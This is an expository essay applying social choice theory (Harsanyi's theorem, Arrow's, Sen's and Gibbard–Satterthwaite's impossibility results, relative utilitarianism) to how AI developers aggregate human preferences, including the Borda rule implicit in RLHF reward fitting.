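The general version of the objection is that utility may not be proportional to wellbeing. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. If two people each have a wellbeing of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, they add up to about 3.2. Total wellbeing is 10 in both cases, yet the planner must prefer the equal split. This is *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem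 alone doesn't rule it out. But they think the theorem implies that a planner who gives priority to the worse off must also think people should be cautious with their own wellbeing, and to the same degree.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to maximise a sum of utilities while refusing to call it welfare, which Harsanyi described as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi had missed Sen's point but was right to be unmoved by it. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what "twice as much wellbeing" meant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes in a warehouse. One box can clearly be bigger than another, but "twice the size" might refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Similarly, we could say that a state of health is half as good as full health if two years in it are as good as one healthy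 year, or if it is as good as a 50% chance of full health and a 50% chance of a neutral state. These methods can give different answers, and Harsanyi chose the second.

One could instead argue that people ought to be neutral about risks to their wellbeing, which would make utility increase linearly with wellbeing. But then a coin toss between doubling your wellbeing and losing all of it would be as good for you as keeping what you have, which Broome finds implausible at first sight.

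Greaves's defence helps justify Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism" more than it helps someone design an AI system. If several measures of wellbeing are equally legitimate, the designer has to choose whether to use the one based on gambles, and that choice can change the answer in the antidepressant example. A designer who aims only to satisfy preferences can ignore wellbeing, but still needs the weights.

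### Comparing one person's gain with another's

In the encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. A sum requires this kind of comparison, which is between utility *differences*: how much each friend would gain, regardless of how well off they already are. Rawls's maximin rule, if applied to utility, requires comparing *levels* instead, because the planner has to know who is worst off.

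Arrow wrote in 1951 that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". Harsanyi thought such comparisons were meaningful but easy to get wrong, especially when the other person comes from a very different culture. His example of a nearly hopeless case was a group who claim to get great pleasure from abstract art that the observer does not enjoy. He thought few public decisions depended on cases like that, but a developer choosing how an assistant should talk about religion or sex in many countries has less reason to be confident that such cases are rare.

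Philosophers disagree about where the comparisons enter the theorem. Broome held that it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey held that we can derive them from a social ranking we already judge fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi, who thought that a planner who obeys the premises has to act *as if* making comparisons, whether or not those comparisons describe any facts. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), an overview of the field, locates the comparisons in the weights. On this reading, any AI system that maximises a weighted sum has an exchange rate between Ruth's gains and Tomas's losses, even if nobody at the company discussed one.

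### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

The most popular way to choose the weights without comparing utilities between people is to score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, then add up everyone's scores. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that this is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, presents their result as an answer to the question Harsanyi left open of how to set the weights.

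The scaling also prevents anyone from swamping the others by reporting enormous utilities, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out. But people can still exaggerate within the scale. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example with two people and three options that can be read as a case of strategic reporting. The second person's utilities are 1/3, 1 and 0. If the first person truthfully reports 1, 1/2 and 0, the second option wins by 1.5 to 1.33. If she reports 1, 0 and 0 instead, her favourite wins by 1.33 to 1.

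A more basic difficulty is that each person's scale depends on the list of options. Suppose one person prefers A to B and two prefer B to A, so B wins 2 to 1. Now add option C. The first person likes C no better than B, but the other two like it so much that B is only a quarter of the way from A to C on their scales.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
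| Third person | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A now beats B by 1 to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If C is available, the reversal does little harm, because C wins anyway. But if C is possible in principle and unavailable today, including it makes the planner pick A even though two of the three people prefer B.

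Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend this behaviour with a borrowed example about five kindergarten children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first plan, and a rule that uses only each child's ranking of the two plans cannot detect what is wrong with it. If the planner also considers that one of the other four might die, the extra toy is worth almost nothing on a scale from death to 1,001 toys. In the same way, option C shows that the second and third people care little about the difference between A and B.

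Peitler and Schlag split Arrow's restriction into two parts. The ranking of two options may not depend on what else is on the menu, or on preferences about options off the menu. Given their other axioms, relaxing the first part slightly leads to scaling over the menu, and relaxing the second slightly leads to scaling over all possible options.

Both versions give a lot of power to whoever writes the list of answers. On the 0–1 scale, the guarded answer beats the full answer by 2.8 to 2 in the antidepressant example. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, which tells the user to stop taking the drug at once. Ruth and Mei find it as bad as a refusal, so their scales don't change. Tomas finds it so much worse than the full answer that the full answer rises from 0 to 0.9 on his scale. The full answer now wins by 2.9 to 2.8, even though all three people think the new answer is worse than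 the guarded one.

Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this sensitivity to options that nobody would choose. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, remove it by measuring each person's scale only over the options, and gambles between options, that the Pareto principle doesn't rule out. In the antidepressant example, those are the full answer, the guarded answer and gambles between them. Ruth and Mei now put the guarded answer at 0 and the full answer at 1, Tomas does the reverse, and the full answer wins by 2 to 1. Adding the fourth answer no longer changes the result, but the repair has changed the winner among the original three answers. It also doesn't help with A, B and C, because the Pareto principle doesn't rule out C.

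Money is another possible common unit. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist can charge students and adults different prices or charge everyone the same. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

| | Different prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total in dollars | $71,250 | $82,500 |
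| Students on a 0–1 scale | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults on a 0–1 scale | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A single price is better if we measure the outcome in dollars. On the 0–1 scale, different prices are better if there are as many students as adults, but a single price is better if students make up less than about 29% of buyers.

The same choice arises in policies for allocating donated hearts. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of weights on the features of an allocation, scales every list to the same geometric length and averages them into one objective. The paper notes that each list could instead be scaled to add up to 1. This choice can change who gets a heart. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about urgency, while another gives expected benefit three times the weight of urgency. One patient is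 a point ahead on urgency, and another is a point and a half ahead on expected benefit. If the lists have equal geometric length, the average weights are 0.66 for urgency and 0.47 for expected benefit, and the second patient gets the heart. If each list adds up to 1, the average weights are 0.625 and 0.375, and the first patient gets it.

### The sum and its rivals

Suppose we have settled how to compare Ana's utility with Ben's, and 0 means the same for both. Four rules then pick four different options. The sum of square roots gives priority to the worse off. The product is called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it to study bargaining.

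| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Lowest (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 21 | **22** | 5.58 | 21 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 16 | 20 | **6.00** | 64 | 4 |
| R | 6 | 11 | 17 | 5.77 | **66** | 6 |
| S | 7 | 8 | 15 | 5.47 | 56 | **7** |

Only the sum satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. Which premises the other three violate depends on how they handle risk, as the earlier choice between 4.9 each and a coin toss for 10 shows.

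A planner can score each final outcome and then average the scores. Maximin gives the sure policy 4.9 and the coin toss 0, the product gives them 24 and 0, and the sum of square roots gives them 4.4 and 3.2. All three rules choose the sure policy although both people prefer the toss, which violates the Pareto principle for gambles. Maximin also violates the strict part of that principle when there is no risk, because it ranks giving Ana and Ben 7 and 8 the same as giving them 7 and 20.

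Alternatively, the planner can work out each person's expected utility first and then apply the rule. The toss gives both people 5, which beats 4.9 under every rule, so the Pareto principle holds. But the planner no longer maximises expected utility. Under maximin, giving Ana 10 and Ben 0 scores 0, as does the reverse, but a coin toss between the two scores 5. Nobody who maximises expected utility values a gamble above both of its possible outcomes. Once the coin has landed, the planner also has a reason to toss again, because the result scores 0 and another toss scores 5. Peitler and Schlag likewise object that no planner who maximises expected utility could choose by Nash's bargaining solution.

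Unlike the other two, priority to the worse off can be consistent with Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose Ana's and Ben's numbers measure wellbeing, and both are cautious enough about risk that their utilities are the square roots of those numbers. Then the sum of square roots is Harsanyi's sum of utilities, so it meets all his conditions.

The rules also differ in the comparisons they need. If we divide Ben's numbers by ten, the sum switches from P to S, while the product still picks R because every product shrinks by the same factor. Nash welfare therefore doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a zero point for each person. If we add 3 to all of Ana's numbers, the sum still picks P, but the product switches from R to Q. Gonczarowski and Segev describe how Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura set the zero point in 1979 by measuring everyone's gains from one of the worst states imaginable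 for all, such as the death of every member of society. A developer who used Nash welfare to choose an assistant's answers would also have to choose a worst state, and a different choice could change which answer wins.

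## What do the impossibility theorems of voting rule out?

Voting doesn't require comparing the size of Ruth's gains with Tomas's, because it uses only the order in which each person ranks the options. But having so little information limits what a voting rule can do. Between 1951 and 2002, economists and philosophers proved several theorems that each take a few conditions most people would want an aggregation rule to meet and show that no rule can meet them all.

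### A cycle among three groups

Suppose Nadia joins Ruth and Tomas. She thinks the assistant should refuse to explain how to come off an antidepressant without a doctor. But if it does answer, she wants a full answer, because people with half the information will guess at the doses. A third of the public agrees with each of the three.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | Full | Guarded | Refusal |
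| Tomas's | Guarded | Refusal | Full |
| Nadia's | Refusal | Full | Guarded |

Majority preferences can form a cycle, a pattern Condorcet described in 1785. For example, two-thirds of the public might prefer a full answer to a guarded one, two-thirds a guarded answer to a refusal, and two-thirds a refusal to a full answer. Whichever response the assistant gives, two-thirds of the public would prefer a specific alternative.

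In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, because the answer that enters last always wins. If the public first votes between full and guarded, and then between the winner and refusal, refusal wins. If it starts with guarded against refusal, full wins, and if it starts with refusal against full, guarded wins.

Cycles may not be common. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. That share grows with the number of voters and options, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, it can fall sharply if people's rankings depart slightly but systematically from randomness.

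### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better than majority voting. He wanted a rule that turns people's rankings into one collective ranking and meets five conditions:

1. *Universal domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. *Ordering*: the collective ranking is complete and free of cycles, though it may contain ties.
3. *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
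4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose every preference becomes the collective preference, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and two people. Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except ordering.

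The proof can use the three rankings in the table. Here, a group *gets its way* if the collective ranking follows its members whenever they agree, whatever everyone else thinks. By the Pareto principle, the group containing everyone gets its way. The main step is to show that any group of two or more that gets its way contains a smaller group that also gets its way.

Suppose the collective ranking follows Ruth and Tomas whenever they agree. Both prefer the guarded answer to a refusal, so the ranking puts the guarded answer above refusal, even though Nadia disagrees. Where does it put the full answer?

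- If full ranks above refusal, Ruth has prevailed alone, because Tomas and Nadia both prefer the refusal.
- If full does not rank above refusal, it must rank below guarded, because guarded is above refusal. Tomas has then prevailed alone, because Ruth and Nadia both prefer full to guarded.

If Ruth prevailed on full against refusal, independence means she will prevail on that pair whenever the other two oppose her, because the group's ranking of the pair may depend only on how each person ranks those two options. She then decides other pairs too. Suppose she ranks full first, refusal second and guarded last, while Tomas and Nadia both put refusal first. Full ranks above refusal because Ruth prevails there, and refusal ranks above guarded because everyone agrees. Full must therefore rank above guarded, however Tomas and Nadia rank those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, which makes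 Ruth a dictator. With a thousand annotators, the argument starts from all thousand and repeatedly splits the group. At each step, one part takes Ruth's ranking, the other takes Tomas's, and everyone outside the group takes Nadia's, until a single annotator remains.

The conflict arises because the rule must handle a cyclic pattern of opinion while treating each pair of options separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that a typical proof needs such a pattern to be possible, whether or not people hold such opinions today.

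A reward model always produces a ranking, whatever comparisons annotators make, and no developer would knowingly let one annotator decide everything. Considered as a rule for combining rankings, a reward model must therefore violate either the Pareto principle or independence for some pattern of opinion. Writing a constitution doesn't avoid this problem. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as the voters, each ranking the possible answers. If three principles ranked the answers as Ruth, Tomas and Nadia do, an instruction to prefer whatever most principles favour would produce a cycle, even if one person had written all three.

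### When misreporting pays

Suppose three annotators rank four draft answers. The first ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Under a Borda count that gives four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first annotator dishonestly moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins. This also violates independence, because the result between A and B flips even though nobody has changed their order of A and B. When critics raised the problem of dishonest voting with Borda, he is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people.

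Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that the problem is general. If a voting rule accepts all rankings, always picks a single winner, has no dictator and allows at least three options to win, then for some set of voters' rankings, at least one voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their own.

People can also gain by misreporting ratings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an annotator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5. Reporting 0 would lower the average to 4, which is closer to the annotator's 3. The median would be 6 either way, so misreporting would not help if the ratings were combined by taking the median.

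That protection holds only if people care about the rating itself. Suppose three annotators rate two answers. The first annotator rates them 6 and 7, the second 3 and 5, and the third 8 and 5. The first answer wins with a median of 6 against 5. If the first annotator, who prefers the second answer, lowers the 6 to 0, the first answer's median falls to 3 and the second answer wins.

The theorem shows that voters can benefit from misreporting their preferences, but it doesn't show that they will misreport them. Paid annotators rarely know how others will vote and have little reason to care which answer wins. A public vote on an assistant's principles is more vulnerable to misreporting, because a campaign group can estimate how others will vote and tell its members what to submit. Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on voters' ignorance to prevent misreporting with relying on obscurity for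 computer security.

### Individual rights against unanimity

In 1970 Amartya Sen found a conflict that doesn't require independence. His example had two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. An AI company could face the same problem with a setting that lets an assistant write explicit fiction. Suppose the company can switch the setting on for Prude, for Lewd or for neither.

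Prude would most like neither to have it, but would rather have it himself than let Lewd have it. Lewd would most like Prude to have it, and would rather have it himself than see it go unused. Suppose each person has the right to decide about his own assistant. Lewd's right then puts "Lewd has it" above "neither has it", and Prude's right puts "neither has it" above "Prude has it". But both prefer "Prude has it" to "Lewd has it", so the Pareto principle ranks those two in that order, which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can accept all rankings, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences and give even two people the final say over one pair of options each.

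The trouble comes from nosy preferences, like Tomas's earlier wish that nobody should receive the full answer. If people cared only about their own assistants, letting everyone choose their own settings would respect both rights and unanimity. But we can't discard all nosy preferences, since the examples in Stanford's textbook include not wanting other people to see bomb-building instructions.

Some critics think Sen's condition misdescribes rights. One alternative treats a right as control over one's own setting, whatever the collective ranking. Lewd then turns the setting on and Prude leaves it off. Both would have preferred the reverse, but nobody has overruled either of them. On this view, Sen's theorem is a problem for an objective that has to rank whole arrangements of society, but much less of a problem for a company that lets users adjust their own assistants.

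### Consistent people, inconsistent verdicts

People can also vote on statements instead of ranking options. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if a contract forbade a particular action and the defendant did it.

| | Contract forbade it | Defendant did it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
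| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three verdicts together contradict the law. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule can always return a complete and consistent set of verdicts if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats people alike, and settles every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone.

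Suppose three members of the public vote on three statements for an assistant's constitution: that the assistant should give whatever medical advice a pharmacist would give, that a pharmacist would explain how to reduce the dose, and that the assistant should explain it. All three voters accept that the third statement is true exactly when the first two are. If they vote like the judges, a constitution built from the majority's verdicts will contradict itself.

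The court can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion and ignore the premises. AI developers face a similar choice. The assistant explains how to reduce the dose if they collect votes on principles and have a model work out what follows, but not if they collect votes on the answers themselves, as in RLHF. So the same three people, voting sincerely, can produce opposite behaviour depending on the developer's method.

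List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority verdicts stay consistent if we can line people up from left to right so that, on every statement, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. The three judges can't be lined up this way because each of them disagrees with the other two on one of the three statements, so whoever stands in the middle would separate two judges who agree on a statement that the middle judge disputes.

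### What the ways out cost

Each theorem applies only if all its conditions hold, so a developer can avoid its result by giving up any one of them.

The most obvious remedy, collecting more than rankings, works only if people's utilities can be compared with each other. Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if each person's utilities have their own arbitrary scale. If utilities are comparable, then ranking options by total utility or by the utility of the worst-off person (maximin) meets all of Arrow's conditions, but voting was supposed to avoid such comparisons.

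Grades such as "good" or "poor" may be an easier way to get information that is comparable across people, but only if people mean the same thing by each grade. Ranking options by their median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left this possibility out. If people can set their thresholds for each grade anywhere, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies again.

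Majority voting also works if people's preferences are similar enough in structure. We can place the three answers on a line by caution, from full to guarded to refusal. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each person has a favourite point on this line and likes answers less the further they are from it. Ruth's and Tomas's rankings fit, but Nadia's doesn't, because she likes both ends better than the middle. If she ranked refusal first, guarded second and full last, the guarded answer would beat each of the others by two to one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majorities never form a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Under these conditions, voters also have no reason to lie about their preferences.

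A developer can't require people to have single-peaked preferences, though. Discussion may help by getting people to see an issue along the same dimension, and evidence from deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a group discussion, is consistent with this. Discussion seems most promising for narrow questions, such as how cautious an assistant should be about medicine. But two answers to a political question can differ in tone, length, slant and choice of facts, so there may be no single dimension along which everyone would place them.

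Most familiar voting rules give up independence instead. Conitzer and colleagues treat this as the general lesson of Arrow's theorem for rankings, because keeping independence leads to dictators, small ruling groups or individual vetoes. Without independence, the list of options affects the result, as it does on the 0–1 scale. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% prefer an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins under a rule that picks the option with the most first places. Language models often produce near-identical answers, so this is a practical concern for AI training.

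The damage depends on the voting rule. Instant runoff would eliminate one floor and transfer its votes to the other, which would win 52 to 48. The Borda rule, which some standard RLHF methods apply implicitly, handles near-duplicates poorly. It does satisfy a weaker form of independence, in which the result between two options can depend on how many others each person ranks between them.

There is also a reasonable case that full independence is too strict. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, were arguably relevant, but Arrow's condition rules out using either. For an AI developer, this suggests using people's rankings of answers the model might realistically give and ignoring their rankings of answers it never would.

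A lottery avoids having to name one winner. The simplest version draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. Nobody gains by lying, everyone has the same influence, and if everyone has the same favourite, it is always chosen. In the cycle, each answer has a one-in-three chance. Conitzer and colleagues think some variation in answers could be fair on controversial questions, since any single answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side.

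But a user who asks the same question twice may get a dosing schedule the first time and a refusal the second. If one person in a hundred thinks the assistant should help with poisonings, the simple lottery follows that person one time in a hundred. (Maximal lotteries avoid this by always choosing an option that beats every other by majority, if there is one.)

Finally, the developer can accept an incomplete ranking and put one answer above another only when everyone agrees. This rule never produces a cycle, but like Adler's rule for comparing lives, it gives everyone a veto. Ruth, Tomas and Nadia don't agree on any pair, but the assistant still has to do something. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, by aashishreddy, contrasts Mishra with Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, who suggest following the values that people broadly share and falling back on fundamental rights where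 they disagree. This is sensible in many cases, but it doesn't help with Prude and Lewd. They agree on one pair and their rights settle the other two, which produces Sen's cycle.

### Is universal alignment impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF and concludes that democratic methods cannot align one AI system with everyone, even if the annotators perfectly represent its users. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

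The first recommendation is sound because the 23 ballots in the first section produced three different winners under three rules. An auditor who sees only the ballots can't tell how a developer combined them.

The argument for narrower models is weaker. Arrow's theorem applies to any group of at least two people with at least three options, so making the group smaller helps only if its members' preferences are more alike. That amounts to restricting preferences, and the restriction can fail in a classroom as easily as in a country. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can protect two people's rights and respect unanimity for every possible set of preferences. It doesn't support Mishra's suggestion that only one annotator's private ethical preferences can ever count.

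Mishra's example doesn't contain Sen's conflict. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party from best to worst. The first ranks them "hard to classify", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second ranks them "not fascist", "hard to classify", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting their individual rights produces the second annotator's order, and that this violates the Pareto principle. But the annotators agree only that "hard to classify" is better than "fascist", and this order respects that.

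Conitzer and colleagues argue that, since every voting rule must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, developers should choose a rule by deciding which violations matter least for the task, and should make the aggregation explicit. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and a rule combines the predictions for a representative sample of the public.

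This reading fits the mathematics better. Arrow called his conditions value judgments. Most social choice theorists now study the trade-offs among them, but listing those trade-offs doesn't determine who may choose between them.

Later work hasn't overturned either the theorems or the ways around them. *Mission Impossible*, a 2026 conference paper, again argues that universal moral alignment is impossible, because no single policy can satisfy groups that make conflicting moral judgments about the same action in the same context. That is true, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. If one group insists that the assistant answer and another insists that it refuse, one of them will be dissatisfied, even though majority voting works well with only two options. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that under deeper disagreement, aggregation can produce a policy that is misaligned with every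 group.

Other researchers are designing rules for the conditions of AI training. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem that the options in alignment are settings of a model's parameters, which nobody could rank one by one. It describes models by their impact instead, so that developers can apply existing social choice results and build in objectives other than the sum of utilities.

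*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) surveys attempts to learn aggregation rules from data. An and Du note that worst-case theorems can rule out methods that would work well on realistic preferences. However, they describe a learned rule's good properties as fragile. The rule may resist manipulation on its training data but fail once people start answering strategically.

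## Which voting rule does training on human feedback already apply?

Developers who fit a reward model rarely choose a voting rule, but the standard fitting method applies one. If the model can give each output any score, and the data cover every pair of outputs, the fitted rewards rank outputs by the Borda rule. Real training meets neither condition exactly, and a small change in how developers prepare the data can replace Borda with a different rule.

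### How fitting a reward produces Borda scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for rating competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each output y a reward r(y) and assumes that the share of annotators who prefer y to z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Two outputs with equal rewards split the annotators evenly. A lead of one point means that 73% prefer the higher output, and a lead of three points means that 95% do. Training looks for the rewards that minimise a loss, to which each recorded comparison adds

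log(1 + exp(r(loser) − r(winner))).

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal rewards, 0.13 if the preferred response's reward is two points higher, and 2.13 if it is two points lower.

Now fix one prompt, suppose the data are unlimited, and write P(y, z) for the actual share of annotators who prefer y to z. The proof has four steps:

1. For each pair, the average loss is −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) log σ(r(z) − r(y)).
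2. If we raise r(y) slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the share the model predicts minus the actual share.
3. At the minimum, these differences must average to zero across all of y's rivals. The average share that the model predicts for y therefore equals the average share that y actually wins, and that average is y's Borda score.
4. Every output faces the same field of rivals (counting an output against itself as a tie), and a higher reward always means a higher predicted average against that field. So the output with the higher Borda score has the higher reward.

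Halpern and colleagues trace the third step to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF.

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote against either B or C by 55 to 45. But its Borda score is (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55, while B scores (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, because everyone prefers it to C. C scores (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225, so the reward model puts B first.

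Minimising the loss gives rewards of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. No three scores can reproduce all three majorities, so the model gets each one wrong:

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The errors cancel in each answer's average, as the third step requires. But anyone who reads the fitted rewards as an estimate of opinion will wrongly conclude that most annotators prefer B to A.

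If we remove C, A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. C is nobody's favourite, yet including it changes which of the other two wins, which violates Arrow's independence condition. If developers draw the answers at random from a pool, the winner switches from A to B when C's share of the pool rises above a tenth. That share usually depends on what the language model happened to generate.

B may still be the better choice. If each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, the 45 give B a 1 and A a 0, and the 55 give A a 1 and C a 0. B then has the higher total unless the 55 give it less than about 0.18, which would make it nearly as bad as C for them. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers backed by a narrow majority. Critics complain that this rewards blandness.

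Borda and majority voting pick the same winner when preferences satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. This condition requires that if a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two majorities. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that, under this condition, an answer that beats every other by majority also has the highest Borda score. The example breaks the condition because B beats C unanimously, while A beats C by only 55 to 45.

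### Voting on the labels first

Many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a reward to these labels gives the *Copeland rule*, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. Keeping only the majority's choice looks like data cleaning, but it changes the winner even though the 100 annotators and the loss are the same. If only one annotator judges each comparison, there is no majority to take, and the result is still Borda.

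Either way, the next stage of training can turn a narrow lead into near-certainty. RLHF multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the developer sets the strength of this effect. If the model starts out equally likely to answer A or B, B's reward lead of 0.53 makes B about 1.7 times as likely as A at a strength of 1, and about 200 times as likely at a strength of 10.

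### What the reward model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is an obvious example, since developers usually pool the data anonymously. Annotators may also have information the model lacks, judge by different criteria, or make mistakes. The training data record only which output an annotator chose, so the reward model cannot distinguish a conflict of values from a mistake.

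The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Including the information raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But users vote 80 to 20 against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

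Borda gives an answer credit for each rival that a person ranks below it, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. The paper proves that the fitted rewards still usually rank options by average utility if the hidden factors only add random variation with the same distribution to every option. It also proves that the rewards can fail to rank options this way even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair. Because the rule is Borda, annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

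As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested these models on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to break a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model did so 52% of the time when trained only on the helpfulness data, 4% when trained only on the harmlessness data, and 25% when trained on both. A model with ranges, trained on both without labels showing which criterion the annotators had used, did so 13% of the time when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

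The improvement came from the pessimistic scoring. When the researchers used the average of each range instead, the same model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32%. Pessimistic scoring makes sense when the hidden context is a safety criterion. But when the hidden context is the annotator's identity, scoring every answer by its lowest plausible value gives the harshest judges something close to a veto.

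### Near-duplicates

Reward fitting inherits the Borda rule's weakness with near-duplicates. Suppose the 100 annotators compare a pool of 20 drafts, with ten versions of A, nine of B and one of C. C makes up a twentieth of the pool, so A has the highest Borda score. Adding two paraphrases of C raises its share above a tenth, so B wins, even though no annotator has changed their mind or learned anything from the paraphrases.

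*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a method as robust to *approximate clones* if adding a near-copy of an output barely changes the existing rewards and the copy gets nearly the same reward as the original. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that standard reward fitting fails this test. In a case study, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The reward model scored romance highest on average. After they added near-copies of some descriptions, it scored art highest.

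The proposed fix gives less weight to outputs in crowded regions. Each output is represented as a point in a space, and its weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other output. On a unit square with outputs at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third output at (0.9, 1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, close to the original's earlier 0.375, and the other weights change only slightly. In the Paris study, applying the weights left the average scores for all three topics roughly the same.

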